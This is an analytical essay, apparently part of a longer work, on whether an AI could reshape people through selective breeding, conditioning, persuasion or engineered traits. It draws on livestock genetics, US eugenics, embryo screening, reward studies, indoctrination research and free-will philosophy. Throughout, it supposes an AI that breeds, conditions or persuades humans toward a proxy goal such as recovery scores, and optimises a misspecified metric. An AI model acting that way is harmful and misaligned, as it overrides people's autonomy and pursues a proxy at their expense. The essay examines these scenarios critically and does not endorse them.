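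The AI couldn't have predicted this by watching people. The observed correlation between two traits combines a genetic part and an environmental part, which can have opposite signs. If good friends both speed up recovery and strengthen attachment, the environmental correlation might be 0.5. With the heritabilities above, the observed correlation would then be about +0.18. Quick recoverers would look slightly more attached than other people, but breeding from them would still produce a less attached population.

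### Why the rates change

If average recovery time kept falling by 14 days a generation, it would reach −10 days after five generations, so the rate can't last. Parents from the top 20% resemble one another more than people in general do, which leaves less inherited variation among their children. If very many genes each have a tiny effect, this alone cuts the second generation's gain from 0.70 to about 0.59. The spread of recovery times shrinks by only about 5%, though, so breeding would at first shift the range of people Habdank wants to preserve more than narrow it.

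Genetic correlations change too, because they depend heavily on how common each gene variant is. A variant that improves both traits can spread until everyone has it, and then it no longer contributes to differences between people. The variants that still differ are more likely to improve one trait and worsen the other, so a trade-off can get worse as breeding continues.

Several long breeding experiments, mostly in mice, eventually stopped producing gains. Rauw and colleagues noted in 1998 that farm animals hadn't reached that point, partly because commercial breeders select less intensely and for several traits at once. Meat chickens may now be close to it. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that birds growing at the apparent biological limit would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's birds, which take 34 or 35 days.

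### What breeders got besides meat and milk

Selective breeding has greatly increased growth in meat chickens. Researchers in Alberta raised three strains on the same modern diet. Breeders had stopped selecting one in 1957 and another in 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. According to the University of Alberta, the birds averaged 905 g, 1,808 g and 4,202 g after 56 days. The 2005 birds also needed far less feed per gram of growth.

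In *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008), vets scored the walking of about 51,000 birds from 176 British flocks shortly before slaughter, after farmers had culled severely lame birds. Of the birds scored, 27.6% walked poorly enough that other studies suggest they may have been in pain, and 3.3% could hardly walk. The main risk factors were linked to fast growth, but farming practice also mattered. At one company, only 8.5% of birds walked poorly on the vets' first visits, against 23% to 30% at the other four. Not every later study has found the link with fast growth. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production among Danish chickens that died on farms.

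Rauw and colleagues collected more than 100 references on side effects in chickens, pigs and dairy cattle. These are some of the comparisons.

| Measure | Selected animals | Unselected animals |
|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens dead by 42 days | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Meat chickens with a cartilage defect of the leg | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Turkeys killed in an outbreak of erysipelas | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Boars with weak hind legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |
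| Days before cows conceived again (20 Holsteins) | 217 | 74 |
| Days before cows conceived again (1,056 Jerseys) | 110 | 99 |

The chicken figures compare a 1991 commercial strain with a 1957 strain of different ancestry, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The most dramatic cattle result comes from the smallest experiment, and another experiment with 625 Holsteins found no difference. Other effects are hard to dispute. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens when mating, and breeders of the heaviest lines switched entirely to artificial insemination. This also removed a natural limit on weight, since birds too heavy to mate would otherwise leave no descendants.

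The usual explanation is that an animal has limited resources, and selection directs them to the chosen trait. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis in which selecting poultry for growth substantially weakened their immune systems. Limited resources help explain why side effects are often bad, but are less useful for predicting a particular side effect. For example, *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports that selecting poultry for body weight reduced aggression in one study, while selecting for egg production increased it in another.

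### Measuring the cage instead of the hen

Hens kept in groups sometimes peck one another to death. A breeder who selects the hens that survive longest may therefore be selecting the ones that kill the others.

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) avoided this by selecting whole groups. He caged hens with the same father together, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family as a unit. The annual death rate fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

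Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the theory behind this. In a group of *n* animals, the value of an animal's genes to the population is

*A*ᴅ + (*n* − 1) × *A*ꜱ,

where *A*ᴅ is their effect on the animal itself and *A*ꜱ is their effect on each companion. Suppose a hen's genes add 10 days to her own life and take 3 days from each of the eight others in her cage. Her total is 10 − 24 = −14 days, although her own record looks excellent. For one crossbred population, Ellen and colleagues predicted that choosing individuals from cages of unrelated birds would *shorten* survival by 8.1 days a generation, while choosing whole cages of full sisters would lengthen it by 24.1.

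Muir had no line of hens chosen individually, so his experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing groups. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* recounts a better test, done with quail. Birds selected only on their own genetic merit for weight got no heavier, and more of them died. A line selected on both that merit and its members' effects on their companions did gain weight.

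The recovery score has the same flaw as a hen's survival record. A man may get over his father's death in a week because his sister handles the funeral, the debts and their mother. He scores well, her recovery takes longer because of him, and an AI that scores individuals would breed from him. Scoring families would catch this but miss families that recover quickly by passing their work to neighbours, so the group being scored has to include everyone the trait affects. For many human traits that group may be a whole society, and nobody could run a breeding programme that needs hundreds of societies to select from.

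Muir concluded that the hens' well-being had improved. It surely had in one respect, since far fewer of them died. But he had bred birds that could tolerate a crowded cage, and the figures are weak evidence of whether they liked living in one. An AI that bred people to withstand hardship could report similar success without removing any of it.

### Breeding for several traits at once

Breeders can prevent some side effects by using a *selection index*, which scores each animal by a weighted total of several traits. In the recovery example, the AI could weight a standard deviation of attachment 0.39 times as heavily as one of quick recovery. Attachment would then stay level, and recovery would still improve by about 0.56 standard deviations a generation instead of 0.70, a fairly small loss of one fifth.

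In the best-known real case, dairy cows bred mainly for milk became less fertile. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch source on agriculture, reports that breeders shifted their attention towards health and reproduction after the problem became apparent around 2000, and that DNA-based selection made it easier to balance these traits with milk yield from about 2010. Fertility has since partly recovered in some countries, including the United States. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* also points to lines of cows and rabbits that combine high output with good health. So breeding doesn't inevitably cause the side effects in the table.

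However, an index protects only the traits it includes. Farmers had a reason to notice infertile cows because they cost them money. Lameness in chickens is a harder case because the remedy reduces output. A slower-growing bird, bred for better welfare, would need 27% more feed energy to reach slaughter weight. An AI with a single goal would have no reason to accept that trade-off, and it might never find out about a loss that doesn't lower recovery scores.

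### Forced sterilisation in the United States

Indiana passed the first law allowing eugenic sterilisation in 1907, and more than 30 US states eventually passed similar laws. Officials used these laws to sterilise more than 60,000 people, about a third of them in California. The practice continued into the 1970s.

The trait they wanted to remove was usually "feeble-mindedness". They identified it from opinions about a person's family and conduct, and from early intelligence tests, which expressed an adult's score as a mental age. When the US Army gave such tests to recruits in the First World War, the average white recruit had a measured mental age of about 13, and nearly half fell into the range psychologists had been calling feeble-minded. In one question, recruits had to choose whether Crisco, a cooking fat, was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food, which tested whether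 they had seen it advertised.

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Virginia argued that Carrie Buck, her mother and her daughter Vivian were all feeble-minded. The evidence about Vivian, then a few months old, was largely a social worker's impression that she didn't look quite normal. Vivian later made her school's honour roll and died at eight.

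The breeder's equation shows how little this could have achieved even on the eugenicists' own assumptions. Suppose intelligence had a heritability of 0.5, and all 60,000 people really were two standard deviations below average. In a population of 130 million, preventing them from having children would have raised the next generation's average by about 0.007 IQ points. An effect that small is impossible to detect, so the officials could never have learned from the results that their measure was faulty.

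A programme large enough to matter would be far more coercive. If only 20% of people are allowed to have children, each of those couples would need about ten to keep the population steady.

### Choosing between embryos

Embryo screening changes which children are born without stopping anyone from having children. When a couple using IVF has several embryos, a laboratory can give each one a *polygenic score*, which adds up the estimated effects of many gene variants. Some companies now sell these scores for traits as well as diseases. Nucleus Genomics, an American firm, launched a service in 2025 that includes scores for intelligence.

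The expected gain, in standard deviations, is roughly

*m* × √(*v*/2).

Here *v* is the share of variation that the score explains, which is halved because siblings differ less than strangers do. *m* is the expected lead of the best of several random draws, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. If a score explained 10% of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of five embryos would gain about 0.26 standard deviations, or 4 points, and choosing the best of ten would gain about 5 points. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 cm of height with the scores of the time. They also found that in large families with grown children, the child with the best height score usually wasn't the tallest. Scores have improved since, so the estimate is probably out of date for height at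 least, but choosing an embryo by its score would still shift the odds only slightly.

These gains also depend on ancestry. Most of the people whose DNA was used to build the scores had European ancestors, and a variant that marks a useful gene in one population may not mark it in another. Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities*, found that accuracy was 78% lower on average in people of African ancestry than in people of European ancestry. An AI that ranked all of humanity by one such score would make many more mistakes about some populations than about others. For schooling and intelligence, part of the accuracy comes from the child's home, because parents who carry the variants also tend to provide a different home. That part of the accuracy disappears when the score is used to compare embryos of the same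 couple.

Selecting people for one trait would also change others, as it does in livestock. Genetic variants associated with more years of schooling are, on average, also associated with a slightly higher risk of bipolar disorder, so choosing embryos for schooling would tend to raise that risk. The effect of choosing one embryo out of five would be very small, but it would build up if an AI selected for schooling in every couple's embryos, generation after generation.

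### What an AI with better genetics could avoid

The livestock percentages don't apply to people. Nobody knows the genetic correlation between quick recovery and attachment, or even whether it is negative. Breeding people is also slow. A hen can have 120 offspring a year and is ready to breed within months, whereas 48 years of human breeding would cover about two generations. An AI that relied on choosing parents would need a century or more to change the population much.

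Better technology would remove much of that delay. Using a perfectly accurate genetic score to choose the best of five embryos would raise a trait with a heritability of 0.5 by 0.58 standard deviations. If someone learned to make human eggs in bulk, choosing from a thousand embryos would raise it by about 1.6. Rauw and colleagues expected new techniques to speed up livestock breeding too, and warned that these would also bring harmful side effects sooner.

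They also called selection without knowledge of the underlying biology a "black box technique", and thought that such knowledge would help breeders foresee and prevent the damage. An AI might have that knowledge. A genetic correlation combines the effects of many genes, and some variants may speed up recovery without affecting attachment. Traits that are inherited together only because their genes are close together on a chromosome can be separated with enough care. Where a single gene affects both traits, the AI would have to speed up recovery some other way or accept the trade-off. So an AI that was a much better geneticist than any human could probably avoid much of what happened to the chickens, provided it also cared about the traits at risk.

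Perfect knowledge of genetics wouldn't correct a mistaken goal. If the creator wanted people who grieve and carry on, but the AI bred for fast recovery, it would get fast recovery sooner and more completely than an AI that knew less. It would also have trouble learning what effect its breeding had. Genes affect grief through childhood, friendships and marriage, so the AI would have to wait for the people it had bred to grow up and lose someone. By then it could already have chosen the next generation.

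## Conditioning: shaping people by reward, teaching and pressure

An AI that conditions people can start with those already alive, and may see results within weeks. Habdank argues that the creator, here a simulator, would have no use for the results. The simulator needs people who stay devoted where nobody can watch, reward or punish them. He says devotion that comes from supervision, pressure, reward or fear lasts only as long as people depend on whatever imposed it.

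He separately argues that coerced lives spoil the training data. The claim about devotion is easier to test, because researchers can change people by paying, teaching or persuading them, then stop and measure how much of the change remains.

### A prediction or a definition

On one reading, the claim predicts that the effects of conditioning won't last once whoever does it is gone. Habdank seems to mean this when he writes that only devotion people generate themselves can survive isolation. But he also says that every commitment has a source, which is upbringing for people and would be training for an AI. He says the test is whether the commitment still depends on that source. He needs this looser test because developers would have to train Simulation Theology into an AI, and he doesn't want that to count as imposing it.

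If "imposed" simply means "would vanish along with its source", the claim that imposed devotion won't last is true by definition. Devotion that lasted would not count as imposed, however harsh the methods used to produce it. An AI could then condition people as it liked, provided it checked that the effect lasted. The claim rules out conditioning as such only if it is read as a prediction that conditioned devotion won't last, and evidence can count against that prediction.

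### Paying people for what they already enjoy

Edward Deci published an early test in *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1971). Twenty-four students worked on block puzzles in three sessions, and in the second he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes and the students could do whatever they liked, including read magazines, while an observer secretly timed how long they kept working on the puzzles.

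The paid students averaged about 248 seconds in the first session, 314 in the second and 199 in the third, after the payments had stopped. The unpaid students went from 214 seconds in the first session to 242 in the third. So the paid students' extra interest disappeared with the payments, and some of their original interest seemed to go as well. But each group had only twelve people, so chance could easily explain the difference.

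Lepper, Greene and Nisbett found a clearer effect in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973). They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens, promised some of them a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One or two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom, with no certificates on offer. The children who had been promised a certificate spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who got nothing and 18.1% for those who got the surprise.

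The psychologists called this *overjustification*. A child who enjoys drawing and also expects a prize has more reason to draw than she needs, and may conclude that she was drawing for the prize. The surprise certificate did no harm, which suggests that the harm came from promising a prize in exchange for drawing rather than from giving one.

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of this kind. The table gives the results in standard deviations. An effect of −0.40 means that, when later free to choose, the average rewarded person did less of the task than about 66% of unrewarded people.

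| What earned the reward | Effect on free choice | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing it well | −0.28 | No clear effect |
| (Praise instead of a prize) | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded in 1994 that rewards did only limited harm to intrinsic motivation, and that this harm was easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed, partly because it averaged dull tasks with interesting ones, although people have no interest in a dull task to lose. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, analysed the two kinds of task separately. They also found harm when experimenters promised a tangible reward for an enjoyable task and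 tied it only loosely to performance. But rewards made people more willing to do dull tasks, and rewards for reaching a definite standard did no harm or even helped.

The two camps disagree less than the subtitle of the 2001 reply, *The myth continues*, suggests. They disagree mainly about rewards for doing well, partly because each team sorted the experiments differently. In the resilience example, both would worry about paying a bonus to a widow who would have gone back to work anyway for the companionship, but not much about praising her.

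These experiments support the prediction fairly well, but they mostly concern puzzles and games, and most participants received rewards only briefly, so they are weak evidence about a programme that lasts for years. A longer trial had a different result. In *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation*, Volpp and colleagues (2009) offered half of 878 employees of an American company up to $750 for giving up smoking. Near the end of the payments, 14.7% of that group had stopped, against 5.0% of the others. About six months later the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%. The gap shrank from 9.7 percentage points to 5.8, so more than half of the effect outlasted the payments. The early weeks without cigarettes are probably the hardest, so people who get through them for money may not need it afterwards.

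### Higher scores with nothing behind them

An AI that rewards people for a score may never produce the trait, and then there is nothing to outlast the reward. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell stated what is now called *Campbell's law*. The more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. This resembles Goodhart's law but adds that the activity itself can get worse. For example, a school under pressure to raise its test results may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out.

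Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s, with cash rewards for schools that improved and penalties for those that declined. Koretz and Barron examined the results in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Between 1992 and 1994, the reading scores of nine- and ten-year-olds on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which would be a very large improvement in two years. Kentucky children of the same age didn't improve on a federal reading test that carried no rewards or penalties.

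The federal test covered somewhat different material, so it might have missed some real learning. But children who read better should do better on any sensible reading test. The most likely explanation is that teachers had prepared children for one particular exam.

The simulator would face the same problem if an AI conditioned people to recover quickly from the setbacks the AI could measure. The simulator plans to use its trained minds in unforeseen places, which amounts to giving them a different test. Habdank also says that devotion includes developing the competence a mission requires, so people who had only learned to pass the AI's test would be little use even if they kept passing it forever.

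### Prisoners of war

The prediction also fits a case in which adults were made to profess beliefs. During the Korean War, Chinese captors lectured American prisoners, made them write confessions, separated them from their leaders and gave privileges to those who co-operated. Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners and described these methods in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). He thought the captors had been quite good at getting men to collaborate but much less good at changing their beliefs. When the prisoners could choose in 1953, 21 Americans stayed with the Communist side and more than 3,500 went home.

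This is the pattern Habdank expects. But the prisoners had defences that a child at school lacks, because they were adults who had grown up elsewhere, knew that their captors were the enemy and had a home to return to.

### Lessons that outlasted the regime

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, the economists Voigtländer and Voth (2015) studied people who had been children in the Third Reich. Nazi schools taught racial hatred throughout the curriculum, and children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. The study used German surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than 50 years after the regime fell in 1945. They covered 264 towns and cities and about 5,300 respondents with German parents and grandparents.

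The surveys included seven questions about Jews, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of the whole sample met this standard, but about 10% of people born in the 1930s did, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or 1940s. After adjusting for education and other differences, they estimated that the share was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among everybody else, 3.6% of whom met the standard.

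The youngest of this group were six when the war ended. People born in the 1920s had spent longer under Nazi teaching. The women among them were also more likely to be committed anti-Semites, but the men weren't. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. In support, they show that in places with more anti-Semitic activity, fewer men of that age survived to enter the sample.

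The number of radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members in a town didn't predict how much more anti-Semitic its children had become, so Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and youth organisations. They reach this conclusion by elimination, because those institutions reached every child and left no group for comparison. The effect was larger where anti-Semitism had been stronger before the Nazis. Based on their estimates, a childhood under the Nazis added about 4 percentage points to the share of committed anti-Semites in places where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes between 1890 and 1912, and about 8 points where those parties had averaged 10% of the vote.

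These children also lived through bombing, defeat and often the loss of a father, and comparing birth years can't fully separate the effect of the lessons from the effects of those experiences. Still, the finding counts against the prediction, because after 1945 nobody rewarded Germans for hating Jews, and in time the schools, the law and public opinion all came to oppose it. Habdank proposes to check whether an AI's commitment is its own by testing whether it holds when nobody is observing and when somebody argues against it. These people kept their hatred through fifty years of argument against it, so by that standard it was their own.

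Voigtländer and Voth also found that in towns where the indoctrination had worked best, people born after 1945, and even those born after 1975, were more anti-Semitic than expected from the towns' earlier voting. Parents may have passed on what the Nazis taught them, so a conditioned trait might spread to people whom nobody conditioned. However, a lasting local influence on both generations could produce the same result.

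The indoctrination was much less effective at changing the population as a whole. Among people born in the 1930s, about nine in ten weren't committed anti-Semites when surveyed. The group's average answer across all seven questions was only 0.35 points more hostile than other people's.

### East Germany and China

In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln looked for the effects of communism on people's attitudes. The division of Germany was a rough experiment, because two populations with a shared history lived under different systems for four decades. In 1997 and 2002, a large household survey asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, sick or old. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to choose the state, even after the economists allowed for differences in income and other circumstances. The gap was widest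 among older people, who had lived under communism the longest.

The gap was also closing. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would almost disappear in one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the convergence to younger people replacing older ones, and two thirds to people changing their minds. The views outlasted the state that had encouraged them, but they weakened within individual lives. Teaching was only one of many possible causes, since someone who has always had a job and a pension from the state may favour that arrangement without having been taught to at school.

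*Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Davide Cantoni and four colleagues, isolates the effect of teaching much better. China introduced new high-school politics textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010, so students of the same age used different books depending on where they lived. The economists surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared the change in attitudes from one year's students to the next in provinces that had just switched textbooks with the change in provinces that hadn't.

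The new textbooks moved many attitudes in the direction the government wanted. Students who had used them thought China more democratic, trusted its officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were modest, at a fraction of a standard deviation, and the evidence that students also behaved differently was mixed. The students had already left school, so the effect had lasted beyond the lessons. But the same government still ran the country and its universities, so the results don't show whether the effect would last without it. The students were also an elite group who had studied the textbooks for a competitive entrance exam, and they may be unusually good at remembering the approved answers.

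### A soldier without orders

In Simulation Theology, devotion means pursuing a mission for years without contact or reward. The conduct of Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, was much closer to this than survey answers are. In late 1944 the army sent him to the Philippine island of Lubang with orders to keep fighting and never surrender. Japan surrendered the following year, but Onoda believed the leaflets and newspapers announcing this were enemy tricks. He stayed in the jungle until 1974, when his former commander flew in and relieved him of duty.

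Onoda was resourceful, faithful and out of contact, much like the interstellar probe that Habdank has in mind. The army had lost its power to reward or punish him almost thirty years before. But he is famous because he was so unusual. Of the four soldiers in his group, one gave himself up in 1950, and Onoda had a companion until 1972. Nobody can say how much of his persistence came from training and how much from character. The group also killed about thirty islanders while fighting a war that had ended. According to Habdank, the simulator may revise its objective during the run, so it might regret having agents who hold so firmly to an old one.

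### What an AI adds

The Nazi regime needed hundreds of thousands of teachers and youth leaders. An AI can talk to each person separately, and experiments since 2024 have measured how well this works.

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations out of date, then argued with each of them for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and about a quarter of them no longer thought the theory more likely than not. Two months later the effect hadn't shrunk. The chatbot mostly used accurate facts that answered each person's own reasons, so the result shows that correction can last, but deception may not last as well.

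The effects of other attempts have faded faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with various models. A month later, follow-up surveys found that only about 36% to 42% of the immediate change remained. This may be because people keep hearing about politics from every side, whereas few of the conspiracy believers are likely to have met anyone who reconstructed their argument for them.

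In several experiments, AI models have matched or beaten human persuaders in short exchanges. Most of these experiments measured people's opinions right after the conversation. Someone can agree with a chatbot briefly and never think about the subject again, so a change of opinion is weak evidence of devotion.

In Habdank's terms, an AI that urged or persuaded its users to believe in the simulator would be pressing devotion on them, and he says that pressed devotion wouldn't survive without the pressure. The conspiracy experiment is evidence against this, at least for beliefs, because the pressure was one short conversation and the change was still there two months later.

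### When the conditioning lasts

Conditioning seems most likely to fade when people still see the payment or the guard as their reason for acting. The students who were paid to do puzzles stopped when the pay stopped, and the prisoners stopped praising communism once they were free. Conditioning seems more likely to last when people gain reasons or habits of their own, as the conspiracy believers and some of the smokers did. Teaching children is the most worrying case, because they can absorb a belief before they have anything to compare it with, and their families may reinforce it. This explanation fits the evidence, but no experiment has compared all these methods on one trait.

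The prediction that only self-generated devotion can survive without enforcement is therefore too strong, because traits that other people instilled can also survive for decades without it. Habdank could reply that people who kept such beliefs had made them their own, which is what he means by internalised. But that would make the claim true by definition again, and it would mean that the Nazi schools had produced the kind of devotion the simulator can use.

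A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Rewards and threats are unreliable ways to produce devotion, and this evidence doesn't show that anyone can produce it in most of a population, let alone together with the competence and independence that the simulator also wants. But a capable AI could try to improve these methods. It could test a thousand ways of teaching resilience, stop each one, and keep those whose effects were still there five years later. An AI that believed devotion produced by pressure was useless would have a particular reason to run that search, because it could use that belief to predict which results the simulator would reject.

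The claim therefore gives people some protection from an AI that relies on bonuses and surveillance, but very little from one that teaches well. To protect people from the second kind, Habdank has to rely on his rule that respect for human choice overrides everything else. He could also argue that a lasting trait is worth less when somebody else produced it, but a follow-up survey can't settle that because it is a claim about value.

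## Whether a produced trait has the value of one that people develop themselves

Suppose an AI stops optimising for recovery scores and produces real resilience. Ruth became resilient over ten years, through two bereavements and many bad months. Ines had a treatment overnight, and she now grieves and carries on as well as Ruth does. No test of how they cope can tell them apart. Whether Ines is what the creator wanted depends on what kind of thing the creator values. Philosophers have mostly discussed this with God as the creator, but the same distinctions apply to developers or a simulator.

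### Three kinds of target

A *state target* depends only on how things are now. Pleasure is the usual example. If a creator wants people to feel pleasure, a pill that produces it is enough.

A *history target* also depends on how the state came about. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna, 2012) compares this with sunburn. Two burns can look identical, but only a burn caused by the sun is a sunburn. Earned virtue is likewise a history target, so if the creator wanted people to earn their resilience, treating a billion people like Ines would produce no earned resilience.

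Requiring that people develop the trait through their own experience protects them less than it seems to. An AI with this target would have no use for the pill, but it could arrange two bereavements for everybody to produce the required experience. Ines might be much safer with an AI that targeted only her present state.

A *choice target* is what people's free choices reveal. Suppose a creator wants to know whether a man is loyal, and half of all people are. Loyal people visit a sick friend 90% of the time and disloyal people 30%. If the man visits, the chance that he is loyal rises from 50% to 75%, but if an AI makes everybody visit, the chance stays at 50%. The AI could instead make everybody truly loyal, and the visits would then be accurate evidence of loyalty. But the creator could no longer find out how the man would have turned out by himself, which may be what the creator wanted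 to know.

If a trait has value only when people freely choose it, a creator can undermine that value just by being too obvious. *Problem of evil* quotes the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who argued that if God told people the consequences of their actions, God would be "far too close" for them to work things out for themselves. An AI that told everyone which traits their maker was looking for would have a similar effect.

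Habdank's simulator is harder to classify. It wants minds that will work on a distant mission. That sounds like a state target, since a probe that copes well is useful wherever its abilities came from. If so, producing the trait is a problem only because of how the simulator trains, as the on-policy argument assumes. But Habdank also insists that devotion must be self-generated, which seems to add a history target, and that needs a separate defence.

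### Why God did not make people good

In *Evil and Omnipotence*, Mackie (1955) discusses an old version of this question while attacking the belief that an all-powerful and wholly good God exists alongside evil. One common defence of that belief is that suffering makes better things possible. Mackie calls happiness a first-order good, and sympathy and heroism second-order goods, because they are only possible where there is some misery. But misery also gives people occasions for cruelty and cowardice, so anyone who uses this defence has to explain those too.

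Believers often explain human wrongdoing by saying that God gave people free will, even though some would misuse it, because freely chosen goodness is worth more than the goodness of "innocent automata". This is close to the claim that a produced trait lacks the value of one that people develop themselves.

Mackie asked why God didn't make people who always freely choose the good. He argued that if a person can freely choose well once, there is no contradiction in their doing so every time, so an all-powerful God could have created people like that. He thought freedom could require some wrong choices only if free choices were random, and he couldn't see why random choices would be valuable. If he is right, an AI would lose nothing of value by producing people who always freely cope with loss.

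Alvin Plantinga's *free-will defence*, set out most fully in 1974, denies that God could simply create people who always freely choose well. A defence argues only that something is logically possible (Pruss 2002, *A New Free Will Defense*). For Plantinga, a choice is free only if nothing determines it beforehand. Suppose a mayor has accepted a large bribe. There may be a fact about whether he would freely have accepted a smaller one, but God can't decide what that fact is without taking away the mayor's freedom. A world where everybody always chooses well is possible, but whether God can bring it about depends partly on what people would freely choose. Perhaps every person God could have created would have gone wrong at least once.

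Plantinga's defence only works if freedom is incompatible with determinism, which Mackie didn't accept. Even if an AI can't guarantee that people will freely make a good choice, it might be able to raise the chance from 60% to 99% by changing their temperaments, and the defence doesn't imply that the resulting choices would be unfree.

### Virtue that people have to earn

John Hick offered a positive reason for God to allow suffering, which goes beyond a defence. According to the course notes *John Hick's Theodicy*, he thinks God made the world as a place for *soul-making*, where people develop qualities such as unselfishness by dealing with real difficulties, rather than as a "hedonistic paradise".

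EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick* identifies two assumptions behind this. The first is that God can't make finished people by decree, because people become good only through their own free responses. The second is that goodness won by facing temptations is richer and more valuable than goodness a person was created with. Hick admits that the second assumption is a value judgement, as Earp points out in *God and the problem of evil*. It offers little to persuade a reader who doesn't already think Ruth's resilience is better than Ines's.

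If nobody can produce virtue by decree, an AI has no reason to try. But if ready-made virtue is possible and merely worth less, the AI can make up the difference in quantity. Suppose earned resilience is worth 10 per person and produced resilience is worth 1, and ordinary life would give earned resilience to 500 million people. That is worth 5 billion in total. Producing resilience in all 8 billion people overnight would be worth 8 billion, even though nobody would then earn it. So Hick's value judgement doesn't support Habdank's much stronger claim that controlled lives are worthless to their creator.

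The main objection to Hick is that he makes suffering a means of building character. Mackie pointed out that an all-powerful God shouldn't need means. Another objection is moral: the person who suffers is often not the one who benefits. A child who dies of leukaemia at four has had no chance to build a character. If her death makes her parents more compassionate, she has been used for their improvement. Hick's answer relies on an afterlife in which everyone, including the child, eventually completes their development.

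An AI that accepted Hick's value judgement without the rest of his religion would have a reason to leave grief untreated, or to cause more of it, but no afterlife in which to compensate the people it broke. Mackie also noted that a God who mainly wants second-order goods isn't benevolent in the ordinary sense, because he doesn't aim to reduce misery. The same would be true of an AI that wanted people to earn resilience.

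### Plum, Ernie and Sally

Mackie and Plantinga disagree about whether a choice can be free if earlier causes settled it. *Determinism* is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. *Compatibilists* think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, and *incompatibilists* think they can't. In recent decades much of this dispute has been about imaginary people whom somebody else has secretly shaped.

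Derk Pereboom's argument uses four cases, and *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* gives the details of Case 1. Just before Professor Plum considers killing somebody called White, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will therefore decide to kill. Plum still reasons, he wants to have the desire he acts on, and he is often selfish anyway. To show that Plum could still respond to reasons, Pereboom supposes that the neuroscientists induce 15 units of egoism, the minimum needed for him to decide to kill White. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, so with 15 he would have spared White.

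*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes the rest of the series. In Case 2, the manipulators program Plum in advance. In Case 3, a selfish society raises him to have the same tendencies. In Case 4, he acquires them in an ordinary deterministic world with no manipulators. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, and that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else whose actions are determined. He doesn't claim that this compels agreement, since a compatibilist who doesn't share his intuition about Case 1 isn't being irrational.

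In Alfred Mele's zygote case, all the manipulation happens before birth. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about.

Ernie resembles a person an AI has farmed, while Plum in Case 1 is closer to someone it has altered as an adult. Case 3 resembles the schools and youth movements that instil beliefs in children. An AI able to breed, raise and treat people could use every method in the series.

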